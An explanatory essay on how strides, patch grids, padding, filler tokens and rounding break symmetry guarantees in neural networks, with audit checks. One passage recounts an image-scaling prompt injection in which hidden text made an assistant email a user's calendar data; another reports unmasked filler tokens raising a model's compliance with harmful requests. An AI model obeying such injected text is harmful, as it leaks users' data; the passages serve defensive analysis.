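Subsampling can also break a guarantee about rotation, and whether it does may depend on a single pixel of input width. Group-equivariant networks of the kind Cohen and Welling introduced are supposed to be exactly equivariant to 90-degree rotations, but Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) found in *Using and Abusing Equivariance* that many of them are not.

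Max pooling over 2 × 2 blocks with a stride of two, starting at the top left, divides a 4 × 4 picture into four blocks. A quarter turn moves each block exactly onto another, so pooling and turning give the same result in either order. On a 5 × 5 picture, the blocks still cover only rows and columns 0 to 3, so pooling discards the last row and the last column. If the middle pixel of the top row is 9 and all the others are 0, pooling keeps the 9. If the picture is turned clockwise first, the top row becomes the right-hand column, which pooling skips, and the output is all zeros.

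The general condition is that the last window must end exactly at the far edge, just as the first begins exactly at the near edge. For input width i, window width k and stride s, this means

(i − k) mod s = 0

Width 4 passes, since 4 − 2 = 2 is divisible by 2, and width 5 fails. Equal padding on both sides adds an even number to i, so it doesn't change the result when the stride is 2.

Every strided layer has to meet the condition. ResNet-18, one of the designs that Edixhoven and colleagues converted, has five successive stride-two stages with odd-width filters. A standard 224-pixel image enters these stages at widths of 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14, and all five fail the condition. A 225-pixel image enters them at widths of 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15, and all five meet it.

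To show that networks can use the gap, Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small, supposedly rotation-invariant network to tell a picture from its rotated copy, which an invariant network cannot do. It succeeded perfectly on 32 × 32 pixel images, while the same architecture failed completely at 33 × 33. Networks also learn to use the gap during ordinary training. On ImageNet, the equivariance error in the last stage rose above its level at random initialisation. The same happened on PatchCamelyon, a collection of tissue images in which orientation carries no meaning.

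The accuracy figures show why a standard test doesn't catch this. In the table, "turned" means the average accuracy over test pictures at all four quarter turns.

| Dataset and test | Ordinary network (%) | Equivariant design, wrong width (%) | Equivariant design, right width (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, upright | 93.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, turned | 52.7 | 79.2 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet, upright | 70.0 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
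| ImageNet, turned | 48.1 | 60.0 | 72.6 |
| PatchCamelyon, upright | 85.4 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| PatchCamelyon, turned | 82.4 | 86.7 | 87.4 |

On upright images, the faulty version is at least as accurate as the correct one, so a team that selects models by standard accuracy may well choose the faulty one. On rotated CIFAR-10 images, the two versions differ by 14 points. On tissue images they differ by less than one point, presumably because the training data already contained every orientation. The fix requires no change to the architecture, but it makes the guarantee depend on the input size, so the written claim should list that size as a condition. If someone later changes the resizing step from 225 to 224 pixels, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the network is unchanged.

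### The patch grid of vision transformers

Many current image models, including the image-reading parts of chat assistants, are vision transformers. They first cut the picture into non-overlapping patches of p × p pixels, often 16 × 16, and turn each patch into one token. This step amounts to a convolution with a stride of p. With 16 × 16 patches, shifting the picture by 16 pixels moves each patch over by one place, but shifting it by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Attention is equivariant to reordering, but that doesn't help with a one-pixel shift because the tokens themselves are different. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes the patching step and proposes a redesign that is about 99 percent consistent under cyclic shifts, including fractional ones.

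Three papers from 2026 examine how the position of this grid affects results. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) took trained models that label every pixel, ran each one four times with the grid moved by half a patch horizontally, vertically, both or neither, then aligned and averaged the four outputs. Averaging would not improve the results if the grid's position made no difference.

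On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 52.90 to 53.53 percent, but the running time was 4.2 times as long. Using sixteen positions raised the overlap to 53.58 percent. Averaging over four shifts chosen without regard to patch size gave 53.22 percent, so about half of the gain comes from averaging over shifts of any kind. The gain was small on this task but larger for matching points between two photographs, where one model's accuracy rose from 24.4 to 28.2 percent.

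Tasks that depend on fine detail show it more clearly. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew grids of coloured cells in a 512 × 512 picture and trained a small readout network to recover each cell's colour from the internal image description of two open models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Accuracy generally fell as the grids got finer, but it peaked locally at 32 × 32 cells, where each cell fills one patch, and at 48 × 48, where three cells span two patches. Cells well inside a patch were easiest to recover, and those split by a patch boundary were hardest. A 64 × 64 grid lines up with the patches but did worse than some neighbouring sizes that don't. Each of its cells touches a patch boundary, whereas the neighbouring sizes include some cells that don't touch one.

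Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked models how many cells a coloured grid had along each side. As the cell width varied, accuracy dropped periodically, exactly when the cell edges lined up with the patch edges. In Qwen3-VL, whose patches are 16 pixels wide, the drops came at cell widths of 48, 64 and 80 pixels. Several proprietary models had similar drops.

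Reading a colour is easiest when the patch contains only that colour, while counting cells is easier when some patches contain an edge. Hu and colleagues attribute the drops to edge information lost when the model cuts the picture into patches. That can't be the whole explanation, because neighbouring patches still differ in colour, and Zhang and colleagues' readout recovered every colour at 32 × 32. The model apparently makes poor use of information it still has.

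An alignment that is good for one task can thus be bad for another, so no single grid position is safe for all of them. For a system that reads tables, forms or screenshots, the practical check is to shift each test picture by every offset from 0 to p − 1 pixels. Shifting it only by multiples of the patch size would not change where the grid falls on the picture.

### Downscaling before the network

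The first subsampling step often happens outside the network. Services shrink large uploads before passing them to the model, and the scaling software can alias in the same way as a strided layer. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein et al., 2020) analyses the scaling functions in three widely used image libraries, OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow. These functions compute each pixel of the small picture from a window of pixels in the large one, moving the window by the shrinking factor each time. If that step is wider than the window, they ignore the pixels in between. Shrinking a picture by a factor of 8 with a two-pixel window uses at most two pixels in eight along each axis, or one in sixteen overall. The small picture can then differ completely from what a person sees in the large one.

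In August 2025 this became a problem for AI assistants. The security firm Trail of Bits reported, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, that an image could look harmless at full size and show readable text once a service had shrunk it. The model could then follow that text as an instruction. The firm demonstrated this on these products:

- Google's Gemini command-line tool, web interface and programming interface
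- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

In the demonstration on the command-line tool, a user uploaded such an image and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address. The attack relied on both aliasing and a setting that approved actions in connected services without asking the user. Trail of Bits used the default configuration of one such connection. As SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* pointed out, users of a command-line tool may never see the rescaled picture. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original instead of the rescaled picture.

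Trail of Bits advises services to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of downscaling images. Where a service must transform an image, it should show the user the version that the model receives. The firm considers it unreliable to look for the least vulnerable scaling function. Quiring and colleagues were more hopeful in 2020. They found that some functions already gave moderate protection, and they built a defence that cleans the pixels the scaling depends on. Trail of Bits' main recommendation is that text inside an image should not be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation, which limits the harm even when hidden text gets through by some other route.

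A follow-up paper, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, November 2026), suggests that the size of the reduction matters a great deal. It tested a different way of hiding text, which worked in 59 percent of cases when a 512-pixel picture shrank to 64 pixels, but in only 7 percent when it shrank to 224. A detector that compares what a model reads at several scales cut the success rate of such attacks from 61 to 24 percent.

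## Check image borders and filler tokens

A network without strides can still lose shift equivariance because images have borders. The proof that convolution is shift equivariant assumes an infinite grid, but a filter at the edge of a real image extends past the pixels. Software usually fills the missing positions with zeros, called zero padding, to keep the feature map the same size as its input. Language models also need filler tokens when they process texts of different lengths together. Engineers tend to treat both kinds of filler as neutral.

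### How zeros mark the edge

If a filter averages three neighbouring values in a row of five ones, with a zero added at each end, the output is 2/3, 1, 1, 1, 2/3. The output shows where the edges are, even though the input was the same everywhere. A second identical layer gives 5/9, 8/9, 1, 8/9, 5/9, so the dip reaches two values inward. It spreads at least one value further with each additional layer.

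A filter can also exploit the border without responding to the zeros. Suppose it copies every value one place to the left. A lone 1 at the right end of the row lands in fourth place, so the largest output is 1. A lone 1 at the left end lands outside the row, so every output is 0. The maximum over all positions therefore reveals which end the 1 was at, even though taking the maximum is meant to discard position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed this with a network that had one 5 × 5 filter, zero padding, a ReLU and global max pooling. It learned to distinguish perfectly between identical patches in the top-left and bottom-right corners.

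In deeper networks, the effect covers the whole picture. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in opposite corners of a black square, then added wider and wider black borders around the square. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two corners apart when the border was 128 pixels wide. Every pixel in a standard 224-pixel picture is within that distance of an edge, since none is more than 112 pixels away.

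### Reading position out of trained networks

Those networks had learned to report location. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether networks trained only to recognise objects also encode it. They froze VGG16 and ResNet-152 and trained one small extra layer to turn their feature maps into a fixed target image that brightens from left to right. The target is the same for every photograph, so the layer can produce it only if the feature maps contain position information.

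The rank correlation between the predicted and the true ramp was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the extra layer worked directly from the pixels. On black images, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.99. A black image has no content that could reveal position, which leaves the borders as the source of that information.

In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) removed the padding from VGG16 but kept its trained weights, and the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. When they read position from one block of layers at a time, the correlation rose from 0.10 in the first block to 0.66 in the last, as one would expect if the signal travels inward. They also compared zero padding with circular padding (which takes values from the opposite edge), replicate padding (which repeats the outermost value) and reflect padding (which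 mirrors the values next to the edge). Zero padding gave the highest read-out, and they concluded that it conveys the most position information.

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, dispute that such scores can rank padding types. They repeated the read-out on five trained ResNet-50 networks for each type. The average scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, but the standard deviations were about 0.2, large enough to obscure the differences between types.

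Their own method uses crops from large satellite images, so the real pixels beyond each crop are available. They run a network on a crop twice, once with ordinary padding and once with the real surroundings instead. They measure the strength of the padding's effect as the average size of the difference between the two sets of features, divided by the spread of the feature values. The table shows these strengths beside the read-out results of Islam and colleagues, which come from a smaller network.

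| Padding | Read-out correlation, small VGG network | Padding effect, untrained ResNet-50 | Padding effect, trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Circular | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Replicate | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Reflect | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Random | – | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| None | 0.20 | – | – |

Training made the effect about 9 times as strong for zero padding and 15 to 33 times as strong for the other types, which all ended up with fairly similar strengths. The effect grew even with random padding, which Lin and colleagues had designed to contain no fixed pattern that a filter could learn. They conclude that networks build up a position signal because it helps them learn.

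Their measure doesn't quite establish this. It averages the sizes of the differences, so errors that vary from picture to picture don't cancel out, and any padding will differ somewhat from the real surroundings. But the figures show that a trained network is still affected by its borders when the padding is less conspicuous.

Some filters specialise in detecting the image border. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, looked for filters whose outputs at the edge stand out even from their most extreme outputs in the middle. They found 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, roughly 2 percent of the filters they examined. The count depends heavily on the threshold. With a slightly looser threshold, they found 193 in ResNet-50.

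Switching these 81 filters in ResNet-50 from zero to reflect padding changed the average probability of most classes, in some cases by 9 or 10 percent. As a control, the same switch in 81 other filters at the same depths had little effect on most classes. But even among the 5,000 validation images whose scores changed most, only 67 got a different label.

### Position after global pooling

Position information can survive global average pooling, even though pooling should remove it. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed how in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They put a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and gave the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 one feature map per cell. They then averaged each map to a single number and took the map with the highest number as the network's prediction of which cell held the photograph. The prediction was right every time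 on grids of up to 7 × 7 cells.

If the "top-left" map is active only when the photograph is at the top left, its average still reveals the position, even though averaging discards where in the map the activity was. The theorem about pooling still holds, but it applies only to equivariant feature maps, and these maps were not equivariant. When Islam and colleagues shuffled the averaged numbers before a final classification layer, location accuracy on the 7 × 7 grid dropped to 21 percent. Object recognition accuracy fell much less, from 82 to 70 percent.

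They also tested how much a working system relies on such channels, using a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They mirrored each picture, ranked the 2,048 averaged channels by how much this changed them, and switched off the top 500. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 74.0 to 64.7 percent. Switching off 500 random channels lowered it only to 70.5 percent. This reliance is probably useful for street scenes, since roads tend to be at the bottom of the picture.

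### Blind spots in a traffic-light detector

In other systems it is dangerous. A publicly available detector found a small traffic light in one frame of a road scene and missed it in the next, although the light had barely moved. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) traced the failure by feeding the network an all-zero image. The first layer's output was constant, but the second layer's deviated in a one-pixel strip along the border. In later layers the strip thickened into lines that moved inward.

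In the detector's layer for small objects, these lines raised the score for "background" in a horizontal band. A clearly visible traffic light inside the band got a detection score of 7 percent, far below the cut-off. Moving the scene up or down made the same light detectable again. Alsallakh and colleagues then recorded the score for a light at each of a series of positions, and the failures coincided with the band.

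Switching to a form of mirror padding made lights in the old blind spots detectable, even before retraining. After retraining, average precision, which measures how well a detector finds lights while avoiding false alarms, rose from 49.6 to 57.0 percent, counting a predicted box as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least half. Average accuracy alone would not have revealed the band of blind spots, since a detector can score well overall and still miss lights at the same height in every frame.

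Input size also contributes, through the same arithmetic that Edixhoven and colleagues found for quarter turns. When a 224-pixel image enters a typical ResNet, the windows of each strided layer cover the padding zeros on the left and top but not those on the right and bottom. The filters therefore process more zeros on the left and top during training and become lopsided. Retraining at 225 pixels largely removed the asymmetry and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65 to 76.01 percent. The best size depends on the network. VGG-16 pools in 2 × 2 blocks without padding, so it needs a multiple of 32, such as 224.

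### Why removing the padding is not enough

Convolution without padding can still reveal the border, because the filter never centres on the outermost pixels and they contribute to fewer outputs. With a 3 × 3 filter, an interior pixel contributes to nine outputs, while a corner pixel contributes to four with zero padding and only one without. This imbalance grows from layer to layer. The left-copying filter also works without padding, because a value at the left-hand end still drops out. Kayhan and van Gemert conclude that unpadded convolution is the variant that leaves a network most able to exploit location.

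An experiment by Lin and colleagues supports this. A network had to tell whether a red square was to the left or the right of a green one on a grey background. In training, one class always appeared in the upper half of the picture and the other in the lower half. An unpadded network scored 100 percent on test pictures with the same arrangement and 30 percent when the halves were swapped, so it had relied on vertical position. Leaving out the padding also lowered VGG-19's accuracy on ImageNet, from 74.1 percent with zero padding to 62.0 percent without it.

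Kayhan and van Gemert had proposed the opposite remedy, adding enough zeros for every pixel to meet every filter weight. In the two-squares test on a black background, this scored 89 percent in both arrangements. When Lin and colleagues made the background grey, the scores were 100 and 5 percent. Black pixels have the value zero, the same as the padding, so the edge between image and padding was undetectable in the first test. Circular padding removes the edge for cyclic shifts, but not for the shifts that occur when a camera moves.

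### Borders in image generation

Some networks benefit from the broken guarantee. A diffusion model generates a picture from random noise by removing a little of the noise at each step. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) derived formulas for the output of small convolutional diffusion models. In an exactly equivariant model, any patch of the new picture can resemble any patch from the training pictures, wherever that training patch was. With zero padding, a corner patch resembles only training patches from the same corner, and edge and interior patches are similarly restricted.

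With this restriction, the formulas predicted the individual outputs of trained ResNets with a median r² (1 is a perfect match) of 0.94 for handwritten digits and 0.90 for CIFAR-10. Models with circular padding, which removes the border, produced digit pictures that looked more like textures and less like separate digits. The border apparently gives the model a fixed point from which to arrange the strokes. These models are small and have no attention, and the theory fits models with attention less well (median r² of 0.77). Still, a team that restores equivariance in a generator should check that its pictures haven't become worse.

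### Filler tokens and the attention mask

Servers often process several texts as a batch, and the usual software requires them to have the same length. The software adds filler tokens to the shorter texts and passes the model a mask marking the real tokens. In each attention layer, the mask sets the scores of the filler tokens to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights exactly zero.

If two real tokens have the values 2 and 4 and equal scores, attention averages them to 3. Adding two filler tokens with the value 0 and the same score would pull the average down to 1.5, but the mask keeps it at 3. The mask works for every setting of the weight matrices, so this is an architectural guarantee. It holds only if the software supplies the right mask and doesn't count the filler when it numbers the positions of the real tokens.

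In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when filler tokens aren't masked. They put up to 128 filler tokens before each prompt to ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and marked the filler as real.

- **Activations.** The models' internal values drifted most in the two Llama 2 models and the smallest Qwen models. The Gemma models barely reacted.
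- **Quality.** Four or more filler tokens were enough to degrade the answers of both Llama 2 models and Qwen-1.8B sharply. In one example, Llama 2 produced gibberish after 16.
- **Bias.** In Llama 3.1 8B, stereotyped answers about age became less frequent with more filler. Those about physical appearance became more frequent at first and then less so.
- **Refusals.** The same model refused most of 200 harmful requests when there were fewer than 32 filler tokens, but complied with 77.5 percent of them at 128.

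The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newer Llama models lost less quality than the older ones. The study also doesn't measure how often masks fail in practice. Himelstein and colleagues call such mistakes a recurring problem in production, but their evidence is mainly two threads on a developer forum. One concerns a widely used library that treats filler as real input if the programmer omits the mask.

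The masked-attention guarantee failed because the software did not meet the theorem's condition. The theorem still holds, so correcting the mask restores the guarantee without retraining. The traffic-light detector's software followed its design, but the design lacked the property. Fixing it required changing the padding, and the full benefit came only with retraining. A safety case should record which kind of failure an auditor has found, because a software fault can return with the next update even if the model stays the same.

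### Checks for borders and filler

The easiest check on an image network is to feed it a uniform picture and look at the feature maps, as Alsallakh and colleagues did. Any structure in the maps comes from the network. Trying several shades helps, since black can hide the effect of zero padding.

The next step is to move one object across the frame on a fixed background and map the score at every position. A band or corner of low scores is a blind spot. Small, regular ripples in the score more likely come from strides or the detector's grid of candidate boxes.

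Mukai and Yamanaka (2023), in *Improving Translation Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Peripheral Prediction Padding*, tested networks that label every pixel. They cut overlapping windows from larger photographs and checked whether a pixel got the same label in each window. With zero padding, the label changed between windows for about 65 percent of pixels. That figure overstates the effect of padding, because moving the window also changes how much of an object is visible, and a window that contains only part of a dog may look like a bird. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same window with its real surroundings in place of the padding.

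Varying the type and amount of padding shows how much a trained network depends on it. Some change in behavior is expected because the network was not trained with the new values, and a control like the 81 random filters helps to interpret that change. No padding type is best everywhere. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend dynamic padding, such as reflect, by default, but reflect had the most label disagreement (84 percent) in Mukai and Yamanaka's comparison.

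For a language model, the auditor should run each request alone without filler, then repeat it with several amounts of filler and with a different filler token. The auditor should compare the model's numerical scores for the next token, because judging the quality of the text could miss a broken mask. The Gemma models, for example, wrote good answers without a mask. If the mask works, the scores should differ only by rounding. Repeating the test with the mask switched off shows whether the test can detect a failure.

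## Check the arithmetic

A network can have the right layers, borders and masks and still break its guarantee slightly, because computers round most numbers. In FP32, the usual format for careful work, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. FP32 keeps 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. The first calculation loses the 1 because the program rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 before subtracting.

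Proofs about real numbers rely on a sum being the same in any order, but a floating-point sum can change with the order because of rounding. The proof that attention is equivariant to reordering rearranges a sum over the tokens, so a program that follows the formula may still give slightly different outputs after a reordering. The order of a sum can also vary between runs, because graphics processors split long sums among many units and may add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. On a busy server, the order can also depend on how many requests the hardware processes together.

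Coarser formats save memory and time, but they round more.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest relative rounding error | Gap between neighbouring numbers near 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| FP32 | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.008 |
| TF32 | 11 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 64 |
| BF16 | 8 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 512 |

A theorem about real numbers therefore holds only approximately in a program. How much the error matters depends on what later steps do to it.

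### Positions in a long text

Most current language models represent word order with rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs turn at different speeds. If Rᵢ is the rotation for position i, the attention score between a query q at position i and a key k at position j is

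(Rᵢq)ᵀ(Rⱼk) = qᵀRᵢᵀRⱼk = qᵀRⱼ₋ᵢk

because turning back i steps and forward j steps amounts to turning j − i steps. For every setting of the weights, the effect of position on the score depends only on the distance between the tokens. Adding 16 to every position should change nothing.

Rounding the rotated arrows breaks this, so two pairs of tokens the same distance apart can get different scores. Suppose q and k are both (1, 0) and the arrows turn by one radian per token. For positions 0 and 1, the rotated arrows, rounded to two decimals, are (1, 0) and (0.54, 0.84), and their score is 0.54. For positions 1 and 2, they are (0.54, 0.84) and (−0.42, 0.91), and their score is 0.5376.

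In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in LLaMA-2-7B by running 50 texts of 4,096 tokens through the model, shifting all the positions by various amounts, and adding up the changes in the attention weights. The shifts changed the weights noticeably in BF16, but the effect disappeared in FP32. In BF16, the effect was much smaller with random parameters than with trained ones. Testing an untrained network is a good way to check a layer design, but it would have missed most of this problem.

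The first token accounted for most of the change, and its share grew as the texts got longer. Without it, the remaining tokens kept the relative property. Wang and colleagues don't establish why, but they suspect that the model uses the first token's position as an absolute reference point. They also suspect a link to "attention sinks", tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever their content. That would fit the measurements, since a small relative error in a large attention weight is a large absolute change.

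Wang and colleagues also tested for an effect on performance. When developers train on several short documents packed into one long window, with a mask separating them, they can number the tokens straight through or restart the numbering at each document. In exact arithmetic, the two schemes give identical models. In the clearest comparison, restarting raised the score on RULER, a test of long-text abilities, from 70.9 to 73.3 at 64,000 tokens and from 64.3 to 65.8 at 128,000. With two other training sets, the gains were smaller and a few scores fell. The experiment shows that the two schemes are not identical in practice, but it is weaker evidence that BF16 makes models worse. Any rounding difference slightly changes the course of training, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance.

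A cruder version of the fault had a more obvious effect in MegaBeam, an Amazon model that reads up to 512,000 tokens. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (Wu and Song, 2025) reports that when the model had to repeat a number hidden in a long text, it consistently dropped the last digit, giving 741811 for 7418118. Wu and Song traced the fault to the use of BF16 in the RoPE calculation. Between 262,144 and 524,288, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2,048 apart, so software that stores positions in this format gives about two thousand consecutive tokens the same position. To correct this, they computed RoPE in FP32 and left the rest of the model in BF16.

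Wu and Song cite Wang and colleagues for a fuller analysis of the issue, but the two papers describe rounding at different steps. The software that Wang and colleagues tested already computed the rotations in FP32, then rounded the rotated queries and keys to BF16 because the fast attention routine required it. The MegaBeam remedy removes the large error in the positions but not the smaller error from this later rounding. An auditor who reads "RoPE runs in FP32" in a model's documentation still needs to ask whether the rotated queries and keys are rounded afterwards.

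Developers often extend a model to longer texts by slowing the rotations, as Wu and Song did. Liu (2026) argues in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* that numerical precision also limits this method. If the slowest arrows turn too little from one token to the next, the number format cannot represent the difference.

### Rotations of molecules

Atomic models that respect rotation combine their features using exact mathematical constants, and rounding introduces small errors that depend on how the molecule is turned. In *Accelerating SO(2)-Equivariant Materials Models Through Low-Precision Emulation*, Lu, Maeder and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in UMA, which predicts forces on atoms, and MALOQ, which predicts a Hamiltonian, a matrix that describes the energies of a material's electrons. They compared the output for a rotated structure with the exactly rotated output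 for the original, took the largest difference in any component, and set a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

| Arithmetic | Equivariance error, both models | MALOQ's prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Within tolerance | Baseline |
| TF32 | Just outside | 21.6 percent higher |
| BF16 | Roughly 100 times the tolerance | 2.5 times as high |
| 8-bit integers, one per number | Similar to BF16 | 9.1 times as high |
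| 8-bit integers, two per number | Within tolerance | Within 0.2 percent |

The last row shows that the label "8-bit" alone is a poor guide to precision. The version in that row splits each number into a coarse part and a remainder, multiplies the parts exactly as integers and adds the results, which keeps 14 binary digits. It was also slightly faster than TF32.

Whether a model passes an equivariance test depends on the tolerance chosen. The widely used library e3nn allows an equivariance error of 10⁻³, and TF32 would stay within that limit. But MALOQ's predictions got worse by a fifth with TF32. Lu and colleagues switched it on for the whole program in that test, so the rotation layers may not account for all of the decline. Rounding can also make an answer wrong by the same amount in every orientation, which an equivariance test cannot detect.

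A program may compute in a coarser number format than its user expects. *E3J* (Peltre, Picard and colleagues, 2026) compared several libraries for equivariant networks against an FP64 reference. All took FP32 inputs and returned FP32 outputs, and most had errors of about 10⁻⁷ or less. The exception was the JAX version of e3nn, with an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. By default, JAX may do matrix multiplications in a coarser format to save time. Setting JAX_DEFAULT_MATMUL_PRECISION to "highest" reduced e3nn's error by a factor of several thousand, bringing it into line with the others.

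Peltre and colleagues measured accuracy rather than equivariance, but the first limits the second. Let f be the exact equivariant function and f̃ the program, and suppose that f̃ is never off by more than δ. Since a rotation g does not change lengths,

‖f̃(g·x) − g·f̃(x)‖ ≤ ‖f̃(g·x) − f(g·x)‖ + ‖g·f(x) − g·f̃(x)‖ ≤ 2δ

The middle step uses f(g·x) = g·f(x), so an error of 4 × 10⁻⁴ in one operation can cause an equivariance error of up to 8 × 10⁻⁴ in that operation. Later layers may enlarge this error.

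Quantization, which stores a network's numbers in very few bits, can do more damage. Suppose a program rounds arrows to whole-number coordinates. The arrow (1.4, 0) rounds to (1, 0), with length 1. If the program first turns the arrow by 45 degrees, it becomes about (0.99, 0.99) and rounds to (1, 1), with length 1.41. Rounding the direction to a fixed list of permitted directions doesn't fully solve this, because some rotations will always turn a permitted direction into one that isn't on the list. In *Preserving Continuous Symmetry in Discrete Spaces*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for a small error instead of none. They round length and direction separately and penalise equivariance errors in training.

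Zhou and colleagues tested this on one molecule, azobenzene, measuring errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström. Plain 8-bit quantization gave an equivariance error of 5.23, and their method, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate values, gave 0.15. The ordinary error in the predicted forces was about 22, so 0.15 is under one percent of the error that users already accept. Even 5.23 is small beside 22, but plain quantization also raised the force error to 102, and a simulation using that model blew up within 100 picoseconds. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to broken symmetry, but the larger force error could destabilise a simulation by itself, and their data don't separate the two causes.

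### Inverses that magnify rounding

Invertible networks have a different guarantee, that the input can always be recovered from the output. Developers use this to calculate how probable an image is under a model, or to save memory in training by recomputing intermediate values from the output instead of storing them. A common building block splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. It leaves x₁ alone and replaces x₂ with s(x₁)·x₂ + t(x₁), where s is never zero. Subtracting t(x₁) and then dividing by s(x₁) recovers x₂ for any weights.

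How well it works with rounded numbers depends on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can magnify a change in its input. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs a and b,

‖F(a) − F(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖

If rounding shifts the output of an invertible network by δ, and the inverse computation adds its own rounding error δ₂, the error in the recovered input is at most L*‖δ‖ + ‖δ₂‖, where L* is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021) use this bound in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* to explain why some of these networks cannot be inverted in practice.

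In the simplest example, every layer has s = 0.1 and t = 0.123456789. Each layer shrinks the difference between two inputs tenfold, so each inverse layer enlarges it tenfold, and L* is 10ⁿ for n layers. After eight layers, the inputs 1 and 2 differ by only 10⁻⁸. Both values are near 0.137, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the program may store them as the same number. In that case, no program could determine which input to return, even though the mathematical inverse still exists. The example stays stable if every s is 1, because the layers then only add.

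The same thing happened in trained networks. Glow, an image model trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, recovered pictures from that collection with an average error of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. On random noise, recovery failed for every image, ending in infinite values. It also failed for 25 to 39 percent of pictures from three other photograph collections, but for none from a set of house numbers. Residual Flow, a rival design with a bounded Lipschitz constant, never failed this way, but its average error on CIFAR-10 was 2.9 × 10⁻², far larger than Glow's. A team that tested only on familiar pictures would therefore have picked Glow, the network that fails on unfamiliar ones. Some developers use such models to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the probabilities a model assigns are not meaningful where its inverse has failed.

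A classifier built from the same kind of layer had an accuracy of 89.1 percent and an infinite recovery error. In one direction the network shrank differences by a factor of 1.9 × 10⁻¹², so its inverse magnified them about 500 billion times. Adding a penalty for strong magnification reduced the recovery error to about 10⁻³, with accuracy at 89.5 percent. Behrmann and colleagues note that such failures are not immediately apparent during training.

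### When rounding stays harmless

A program can depart from its formula without any noticeable effect. ALiBi, an alternative to RoPE, subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens, then takes exponentials to get the weights. Every weight is positive in the formula, but a program stores the weights of distant tokens as zero when they are too small for its number format. In *When Attention Goes Blind*, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) calculate that in a typical layer with 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), the head with the steepest penalty ignores every token about 124 or more positions back.

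Schröder and colleagues argue that rounding attention weights to zero can seriously impair retrieval. When they based the distance penalty on the logarithm of the distance, small models' scores for recalling a passphrase beyond their training length rose from 0.08 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. But capping the original penalty just before the weights reached zero left the score at 0.08. A weight of 10⁻³⁹ contributes no more in practice than zero. The steep penalty, which is part of the design, therefore explains the poor recall better than the rounding does.

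Rounding errors become a problem when later computation magnifies them. In the invertible networks, the layers themselves magnified them. A hard decision can also do this, since a tiny change can flip the label when two classes have almost equal scores. Errors can also build up through repetition. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations of two million steps, over which independent random errors typically add up to about 1,400 times a single error, while errors that are always in the same direction add up to two million times a single error.

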